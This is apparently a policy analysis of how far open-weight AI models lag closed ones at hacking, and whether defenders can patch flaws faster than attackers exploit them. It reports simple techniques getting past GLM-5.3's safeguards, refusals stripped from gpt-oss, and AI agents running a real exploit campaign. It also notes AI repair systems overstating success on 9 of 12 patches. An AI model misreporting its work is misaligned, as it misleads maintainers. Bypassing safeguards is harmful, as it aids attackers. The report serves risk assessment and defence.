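Filtering training data works best if the unwanted ability depends on material that other abilities do not need. Hacking and programming overlap heavily. A model must find the same flaw in the hospital's image viewer whether it is repairing the software or attacking it. The later steps of an exploit, such as getting past the protections around a program's memory, are more specialised. Removing examples of those steps might weaken a model's exploits without doing much harm to its ordinary programming.

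Moonshot's results are consistent with this partial overlap. The filtered model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%, so the security material helped. But the filtered model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. General training in coding and working as an agent probably accounts for much of that gain.

The experiment does not show how well a model would hack if it had never learned from security material. K3.1 Pro started from K3, and the filtering applied only to the later training, so it could still draw on whatever K3 had learned about security. Filtering the data from the beginning might achieve a larger reduction, but it would cost more because the developer would have to redo the whole training.

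The published scores also do not show how much, if at all, filtering reduced ordinary coding ability. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The filtered model is therefore strong at coding, but measuring any loss would require the unfiltered build's score on the same test.

The evidence on filtering in OpenAI's study comes from biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Wallace and colleagues expected the closed model o4-mini to do better at biology because it had similar general abilities without this reduction. After they removed its refusals in the same way as gpt-oss's, the two models performed about equally well, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

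This result is weaker evidence against filtering than it may appear, because half of a large collection may still be enough to learn from and the two models may have differed in other ways. Moonshot compared two similar builds of the same model, so the difference is easier to attribute to filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien and others that Wallace and colleagues cite, reported a more favourable result, with filtered pre-training data making an open-weight model's safeguards harder to tamper with.

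Even so, success in biology might not carry over to hacking. Wallace and colleagues suggest that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning, and a developer can withhold knowledge by leaving documents out of the training data. But in their cyber tests, gpt-oss failed mostly because it was a poor agent. Developers are working hard to make models better agents for commercial reasons, and each improvement is likely to help with hacking too.

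An attacker can also try to restore the missing material by fine-tuning the model. OpenAI's experience suggests that this might achieve little, because training on 264 challenges barely improved gpt-oss. But K3.1 Pro is a much better agent and may learn more from the same training. The unfiltered build gives a rough idea of what such an attacker could recover. If fine-tuning raised the released model from 81.0% to 90.5%, it would again be ahead of DeepSeek's published score. However, the attacker could also fine-tune DeepSeek's model, so a fair estimate of the marginal risk would compare the two models after the same hostile training.

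## British and American government tests of open-weight models

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested the leading open-weight models since late 2025. They can run the same tests on models from rival companies, and they have no model of their own to release. By contrast, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a single closed model on cyber tasks, and Moonshot relied on an exploit test that nobody else can run.

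### How AISI measures the capability lag

AISI measures the capability lag in months. It tests an open-weight model, finds the frontier closed model with the most similar results, and counts the time between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used short tasks and cyber ranges.

Each of the 70 short tasks tests a particular skill, such as breaking into a website, reverse engineering a program or defeating a cipher. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

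| Level | Typical person who could solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task and can process up to 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt.

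The main cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI runs each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and records the average number of steps it completes.

### The July 2026 results

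AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

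That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged behind the best closed models by more than seven months on long attacks.

AISI gives the range results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. The cause matters for misuse because an attacker can make up for poor planning with better software or occasional human direction, but a missing skill is harder to supply.

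CAISI reached a similar estimate using different tests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cyber abilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. CAISI's earlier work also supports AISI's finding of a longer lag in 2025. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, the model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI's older GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

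The lag can shorten without the difference in ability shrinking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, scored 57.2%. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

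### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint test on July 23, before the weights became public. The agencies could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3.

One was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score reflects how far the model gets through 16 increasingly advanced abilities. The lowest levels include reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Higher levels include reading and changing chosen parts of memory, then redirecting the program. The highest level is arbitrary code execution,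 the ability to run any code.

NIST reported that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The difference was greatest at the highest level of exploitation, arbitrary code execution, which K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the leading closed models achieved on an average of 20.

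K3's 32% therefore represents partial exploits. An unskilled attacker could do little with one, but an expert might finish it by hand and save days of work. Even a score of 100% would not mean a complete attack on a Chrome user, because V8 runs inside a sandbox, a further barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer.

The agencies also ran K3 on The Last Ones. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, and without that run its average would have been about step 15. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

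Four closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of their ten runs. According to the blogger profserious in *The 'Mythos Moment'*, Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs when AISI first tested it. With only ten runs, a model that completes one could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so K3's result does not establish that it was less reliable than Mythos Preview was in that first test. K3's lower average is stronger evidence that it trailed the best closed models.

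### Tests after the weights came out

Moonshot later published K3's weights, as TechInformed confirmed. The security company Irregular then ran the model on its own servers, as any attacker with enough hardware could. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often finished scouting the target or carried out an early stage of the attack, but had solved none of the challenges.

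At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved a CyScenarioBench challenge. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, so K3 followed within months. But K3 produced no verified result on FrontierCyber, where models must find new flaws in real systems. Irregular thinks K3 trails closed models mainly in reliability over long operations, and less in security knowledge.

Z.AI overtook Moonshot in August with GLM-5.3. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because it considered the model so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's and close to the 57.2% that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview. On September 17, CAISI named GLM-5.3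 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI safety institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported the Anthropic tests of GLM-5.3 that the two House committees cited. Z.AI announced the model about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model quickly came close to repeating the April jump in exploit development.

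The research group Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. It combines many security tests into one index, and Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The estimates can differ because a sudden improvement in closed models can make a small gap in ability look like a long lag. If closed models improve sharply in April, an open-weight model that falls slightly short of the new level may count as level only with closed models from before April. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months, so open-weight models seem to trail somewhat further in hacking than in other work.

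### Defenders, hidden ability and safeguards

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody monitors the simulated network, no security software blocks the intruder, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure there was a route to the goal. On a real hospital network, the first clumsy attempt might alert someone who disconnects the infected machine, and there might be no route to the patient records. Success on a range is therefore good evidence that a model could attack a neglected network, but weak evidence that it could attack a defended one.

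The tests may also underestimate open-weight models. AISI made no special effort at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better instructions, tools or extra training, and it thinks its results are slightly too low as a result. Z.AI built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model and attributed every improvement in GLM-5.3 to further training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). This suggests that the weights of GLM-5.2 had much more potential than the July tests measured. Few attackers could match Z.AI's skill and equipment, so GLM-5.3 is closer to an upper limit on what they could have made from the older weights than to a typical result.

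In the joint test, AISI and CAISI also tested the closed models without their system-level safeguards, the filters and other controls that a provider places around a model. Ordinary customers don't get this access. It is the right choice for measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because refusals would make the closed models look less capable than they are.

However, comparing open-weight models' scores with those of closed models is the wrong way to apply NTIA's first condition, under which a release adds marginal risk only if it helps attackers more than a closed model would. Criminals cannot use the closed models as AISI and CAISI tested them, only the public versions, whose safeguards may stop their work partway. An open-weight model that scores well below the closed models can therefore still be the most useful one an attacker can get.

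How much this matters depends on how well the safeguards work. K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the range. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. According to Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this result, but the result fits what AISI and CAISI found with K3 and GLM-5.2.

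### Finding flaws and exploiting them

ExploitBench gives the model information about the flaw, so it does not measure whether the model could have found the flaw itself. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws became important in April 2026, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had done both with serious flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic released the model early to defenders under the name Project Glasswing.

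Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, doubted that finding the flaws required such a model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave the relevant code from two of Anthropic's showcase examples to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models spotted the easier flaw, a 17-year-old memory error in the operating system FreeBSD, much like the one in the hospital's image viewer. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

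The other flaw was in OpenBSD, a related operating system. It went undetected for 27 years because it appears only when certain numbers are so large that comparing them gives the wrong answer. gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the whole problem, Kimi K2 reconstructed part of it, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

Fort concludes that AI security work depends mainly on the system that chooses which code a model examines and checks the model's answers. AISLE sells such a system. The experiment supports the narrower claim that small open-weight models could already recognise some serious flaws once shown where to look.

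Knowing where to look is a large part of finding a vulnerability, because some models also report flaws in code that has been repaired. A reader who criticised the experiment gave one of its models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions of the code through several models, three times each. Every model found the flaw in the faulty version each time, but gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 also reported it in the repaired version each time. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

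Suppose the hospital's image viewer contains 10,000 functions, ten of which have a dangerous flaw. A model that reports a flaw in every function would find all ten but be useless. Even a model that recognises all ten flaws and wrongly reports only 5% of the sound functions would produce about 500 false alarms, or 50 for every real flaw, and somebody would have to check them all. A researcher who gives the model only one faulty function doesn't test how it would handle the 9,990 sound ones.

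A model given selected code also doesn't have to connect distant parts of a program. A function that copies data without checking its length is harmless if another function has already checked the length, and a model searching the whole program has to find out whether one has. The models Fort tested received some of this context in the prompt, and for OpenBSD they also received a hint about the kind of error to consider. He acknowledges that their results are an upper limit on how well they would do searching a whole program alone. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 demonstration with ChatGPT and Llama 2 had the same limitation.

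None of the models in Fort's experiment built a working exploit. They described plausible methods, which he did not test. None proposed the technique Mythos Preview had used, which was to split an attack too large for the available space into 15 pieces and deliver them separately.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions for the two abilities. In exploit development, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics had judged the two models equally good at hacking partly because of tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

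Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities, partly because every public test had become too easy for the best models. At 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, so the increase might be due more to extra searching than to a better model. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

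Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in discovery was that it raised few false alarms, which Epoch AI attributes partly to its skill with exploits. A model can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by turning it into a working attack. In the image viewer example, a model that can do this could dismiss most of the 500 false alarms without a person reading them. Getting better at exploitation therefore also makes a model's discoveries more useful, both to the software's maker and to an attacker.

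This helps explain why GLM-5.3 is a larger change than AISLE's results alone would suggest. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* reports that Z.AI, working with Chinese universities and security companies, used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Specialists took part, so an amateur with the same weights would probably find far fewer. But the work covered real projects, where nobody had marked the faulty functions in advance.

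Epoch AI also tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit a current browser. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before the updated program reaches users, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 try this on six releases of Firefox. For all six, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. On the most recent releases, the model needed a second, undisclosed flaw as well as the published fix. The same approach failed against Chrome.

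### The cost of running a large model

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued in April 2026 that publishing weights gives attackers little if they cannot afford to run the model. Its guess was that a model like Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end graphics processors, costing roughly $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could pay for that than could download the weights, so an open-weight equivalent would mainly help attackers who were already capable.

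The prices AISI recorded in July are much lower. Its cost per task covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and is based on the prices each developer advertised:

| Model | Cost per task | Cost of a full range run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | $46 |
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | $85 |

On the short tasks, V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as the closed model it matched. Each V4-Pro run at the simulated company cost $1.19, so an attacker could make 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro would not get as far in each.

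These prices resolve only part of the objection. A hosting company can charge so little because many customers share its machines, but it can also monitor them. An attacker who wants complete privacy has to pay for the whole server. At $10,000 a day, a two-day attempt to build an exploit would cost $20,000 if the server did nothing else. If costs rise in proportion to model size, running K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would cost about $7,000 for the same two days. An amateur would probably not pay that, but a state agency or an established ransomware gang could, and could run many attempts on the server at once.

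Z.AI came close to matching Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by training GLM-5.2's base model further, without making it larger. The same hardware can therefore run a model that is much better at hacking than any it could run two months earlier. This also weakens the objection, which was partly based on the assumption that an open-weight model would have to be enormous to match Mythos Preview.

Each complete, successful exploit of a Firefox release took Ament and colleagues about $1,000 of computing, but they had spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment before the cost fell that low. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced nothing. The initial cost falls for everyone else if whoever pays it shares the resulting software.

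### From added risk to time for preparation

AISI presents the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues asked whether open-weight models add to the risk at all. Measuring a lag instead means assuming that open-weight models will eventually reach the level of today's closed models, and asking whether defenders can be ready by then.

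Suppose a closed model that can exploit flaws like the one in the image viewer comes out on January 1. The viewer's maker uses it to find the flaw and publishes a patch two months later, and the hospital takes another five months to install it, until August 1. If open-weight models lag closed ones by ten months, attackers get a comparable model on November 1, three months after the hospital installs the patch. If the lag is five months, they get one on June 1, and the hospital is exposed for two months even though patching took no longer.

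Defenders' preparation time begins only when they can use the closed model. Organisations outside Project Glasswing therefore had less time, or had to rely on its members to find and repair flaws in shared software. When the period ends depends on what open-weight developers decide. Z.AI's two-week delay added little to a lag of several months. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro could give defenders more time, but only if no other developer publishes an equally capable model.

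Defenders also have more time to prepare for some abilities than for others. For recognising simple flaws in code that someone has already singled out, AISLE's results suggest that defenders have no time left, because cheap open-weight models can do it now. For building exploits, the lag between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was about four months. No one has measured the lag for attacks on actively defended networks, because the test ranges have no active defenders.

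## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Extra time helps defenders only if they use it to fix software and install the fixes. In reaching their 2024 verdict, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws and would invest in using them. Anthropic gave selected defenders that kind of access in April 2026 and has published counts of the flaws found and patched since then.

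### Who received Mythos Preview first

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on April 7, with partners that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Anthropic considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company started with organisations whose software many others depend on, because a fix at one of them can protect many users.

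The project had about 50 partners by May. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program in October and created three tiers of access. That older program let security professionals use Anthropic's models without some of the safeguards against misuse.

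The assumption about better tools held for these organisations, at least for a few months. A hospital outside the project benefited only when a partner fixed software the hospital used.

### How many flaws were patched

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

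Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and progress there was much slower. By May 22 it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it was probably missing patches released without an announcement. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

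The later counts cover flaws of every severity, so the 75 is the wrong starting point for measuring progress. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the equivalent figures for May, and the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives them for November:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
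| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Over the same period, the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic sent maintainers roughly 650 reports a month, while they released roughly 100 patches.

Some reports in the queue don't describe dangerous flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. Other reports describe real bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

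*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower total of 217 fixes. VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, whereas the dashboard counts all the patches Anthropic knows about. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work, or about 0.5% of the year's new entries.

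VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws, and it doubts that they are as dangerous as Anthropic implied. The low number could mean that attackers have little use for these flaws or that maintainers repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the project.

The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic has asked outsiders to trust its figures without the details. The ledger partly addresses this objection by including a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding. Anyone can later use the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed the details, but it cannot show that the flaw is serious or even real.

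### Why repair fell behind discovery

Someone has to check the flaws that a model reports. Six outside security firms reproduce the candidate flaws that Anthropic sends them, judge their severity and write reports for maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its human capacity to validate findings was still the bottleneck.

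That October announcement introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who sign up, without human review, so the maintainers have to check them. VulnCheck reported on the first results from curl, a heavily audited transfer program. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. They had therefore accepted only 24% of the reports they had assessed, compared with the 94% that the outside firms confirmed. New flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, so results may be better for other projects, but each rejected report still takes up a maintainer's time.

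Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. A high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies can patch their own code faster because, unlike some open-source projects, they have staff to assign to the work. Anthropic reports that business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks.

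The dashboard stops counting once maintainers release a patch, but users are not safe until they install it. One of the repaired flaws would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. It was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. When a library is built into a device, the manufacturer has to include the patched version in an update, and the owner has to install that update.

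In the meantime, attackers can act within hours. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop and run exploits, broke into a first real system in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

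Suppose the makers of hospital software find 100 flaws a month and fix 80. Their backlog grows by 20 a month. AI then speeds up discovery fourfold, either alone or together with repair:

| | Found per month | Fixed per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| Discovery four times faster | 400 | 80 | 3,840 |
| Both four times faster | 400 | 320 | 960 |

The backlog grows 16 times as fast when only discovery speeds up, and four times as fast when discovery and fixing speed up equally, even though the makers still fix 80% of what they find. To stop the backlog growing, they would have to fix 400 vulnerabilities a month, five times as many as before.

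A backlog of known flaws can grow without making the software more dangerous, because the flaws were there before anyone found them. A flaw becomes more dangerous only if its discovery helps attackers learn of it, or if attackers are getting better at finding it themselves.

The total number of flaws matters too. If software contains 4,800 flaws and gains no new ones, its makers might need 48 months to find them all and 60 months to fix them. If finding and fixing both become four times faster, they need 12 months and 15 months. The backlog of flaws found but not yet fixed still peaks at 960, but the software is free of flaws 45 months sooner. If only finding speeds up, the backlog peaks at 3,840 and the makers still need 60 months to fix everything.

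The long-term benefit therefore depends on programmers adding new flaws more slowly than old ones disappear. AI could lower or raise the rate of new flaws, since it can check code before release but also helps people write much more of it.

### The queueing model

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add attackers to this kind of calculation. They treat a system's open vulnerabilities as a queue. A new vulnerability joins the queue when someone creates or discovers it, and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it:

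**open flaws next period = open flaws now + new flaws − patched flaws − exploited flaws**

In the simplest version of the model, defenders have a fixed patching capacity. Attackers have more targets when more flaws are open, so they exploit flaws at a rate proportional to the number open. A backlog therefore increases exploitation but doesn't speed up patching.

The team then introduced an AI amplification factor of four. On the attacking side, it multiplies both the arrival of new flaws and the rate of exploitation. On the defending side, it multiplies patching capacity. Rates in the table are per unit of time:

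| Case | New flaws | Patching capacity | Average queue, relative to a reference size | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 42.48% | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 42.48% | 8.24 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 80.54% | 13.23 |

The 80.54% is the average number of open flaws as a percentage of a reference size that the team chose for its graphs. It is not the chance that attackers break in or the share of flaws they exploit. The exploits in the last column are closer to a measure of harm. When only attackers have AI, exploits rise more than sixfold, although the amplification is fourfold.

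With AI on both sides, the queue stays the same size but everything happens four times as fast, so exploits also quadruple. Yun and colleagues conclude that matching attackers' acceleration may not be enough, but this result depends on their assumption that AI also quadruples the supply of new flaws. Dividing exploits by new flaws shows that 41% of flaws end in an exploit both without AI and with AI on both sides, compared with 66% when only attackers have AI.

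If AI quadrupled patching while the number of new flaws stayed at 5, defenders could patch 10 and would have capacity to spare. In another of the team's examples, with 100 new flaws per unit of time, adding spare capacity by raising the number defenders could patch from 100 to 200 cut the number attackers exploited from 6.79 to 0.29.

The exact figures in the table deserve little weight because they don't balance. In a stable queue, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive. If 5 arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, which is more than the 2.06 reported. The same reasoning gives minimums of 10 when both sides have AI and 17.5 when only attackers do. The order of the three cases is unchanged, so the main conclusion still holds.

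The team also compared a more realistic version of the model with records of 4,410 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, found in 260 open-source projects. Very long delays before a patch were much more common than a simple model would predict. The typical repair time can therefore look reassuring even though a minority of flaws stay open for a long time. In a simulation with the same data, however, reallocating a fixed maintenance budget as the queue changed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90%.

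Cosandal and colleagues, who include two members of the earlier team, modelled how many attackers gather around each flaw. In their model, attackers attract more attackers until someone patches the flaw. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they clear the patching queue.

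At the start of the example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20. A flaw suffers 34 exploits on average. Doubling both sides' abilities raises the three rates to 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20. Patching is still faster than the attackers' growth, but discovery is now slower, so the average number of exploits becomes infinite. This happens because the rare flaws that nobody discovers for a long time dominate the calculation. Real attackers are limited in number, so the infinite average is best read as a warning about those flaws.

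This calculation also depends on what AI is assumed to speed up. The team doubled the rate at which attackers gather but left unchanged the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and moves on. If that rate also doubles, the formula gives fewer than seven exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. Neither model can establish which side AI favours, because each result depends on which activities the modellers choose to accelerate. Both models do show that a defender can improve as much as an attacker and still lose ground if either discovery or repair is too slow.

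### Repairs under a second attack

In a more direct comparison, AI systems attacked and repaired the same software. For *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) built five test environments from flaws with no public description or fix, so a model could not look up the answer. Four involved flaws the researchers had investigated, and the fifth used a protocol they had altered for the test.

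The team gave seven AI systems up to three hours per task. An attacker had to submit an exploit, while a defender had to submit a repair that also kept the program working. Fixed tests awarded each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit:

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
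| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. It also scored higher in two further environments that tested flaws in cryptography. The scores are not strictly comparable, because half credit for an exploit is not equivalent to half credit for a repair. The first five environments were also chosen to suit the researchers' expertise and are too few to represent software in general.

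The team ran a larger test on 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws, where an attack succeeded if it triggered the flaw and a repair succeeded if it stopped the trigger from working. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs. The newer model succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs, although there was room for improvement in both. If future models followed this pattern, further improvements would help attackers more than defenders, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

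The researchers then let an attacking system read the defender's patches and try again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This count overstates how often the attacker got past a sound patch, because the attacker also won if the patch broke the program or failed to build. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, and the rounds were not independent, since the same systems carried on from one to the next.

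The problem is easier to isolate in the 524 test periods in which the defender had stopped the original exploit. In 92 of them (18%), a different exploit still worked. Some of these tests ran before the defender had finished, so the failure rate for final patches may be lower. But stopping the exploit included in a bug report does not prove that the flaw is gone.

The defending systems also often overstated their success. Of the 12 repairs to the non-public software that they reported as complete, 9 earned less than full credit. Maintainers therefore still have to test an AI-written patch that comes with a bug report. This limits how much AI can ease the shortage of maintainers' time, unless the tests become more thorough.

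### Defending with open weights

In the same experiment, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had the highest repair score of the seven systems, 0.32 compared with 0.22 for the closed Claude Opus 5. Their attack scores were almost equal, at 0.59 and 0.60. The sample is small, but it suggests that defenders can use open-weight models without getting much worse repairs. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 for repair work also gets a model that is about as good at attacking as Claude Opus 5 was in this experiment.

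Open weights also let defenders keep confidential material in-house, as NTIA noted. The maker of the hospital's image viewer could search its own code with an open-weight model even if it had promised customers that no other company would see the code. It could also keep using the same version of the model for years.

With open-weight models, defenders also avoid the restrictions that developers of closed models impose. Safeguards against hacking can hinder legitimate security work because the requests look alike. Anthropic's verification program is partly meant to solve this problem, but maintainers have to apply and be accepted. Open-weight models require no application, which is most useful to small teams and to people in countries where closed models are unavailable.

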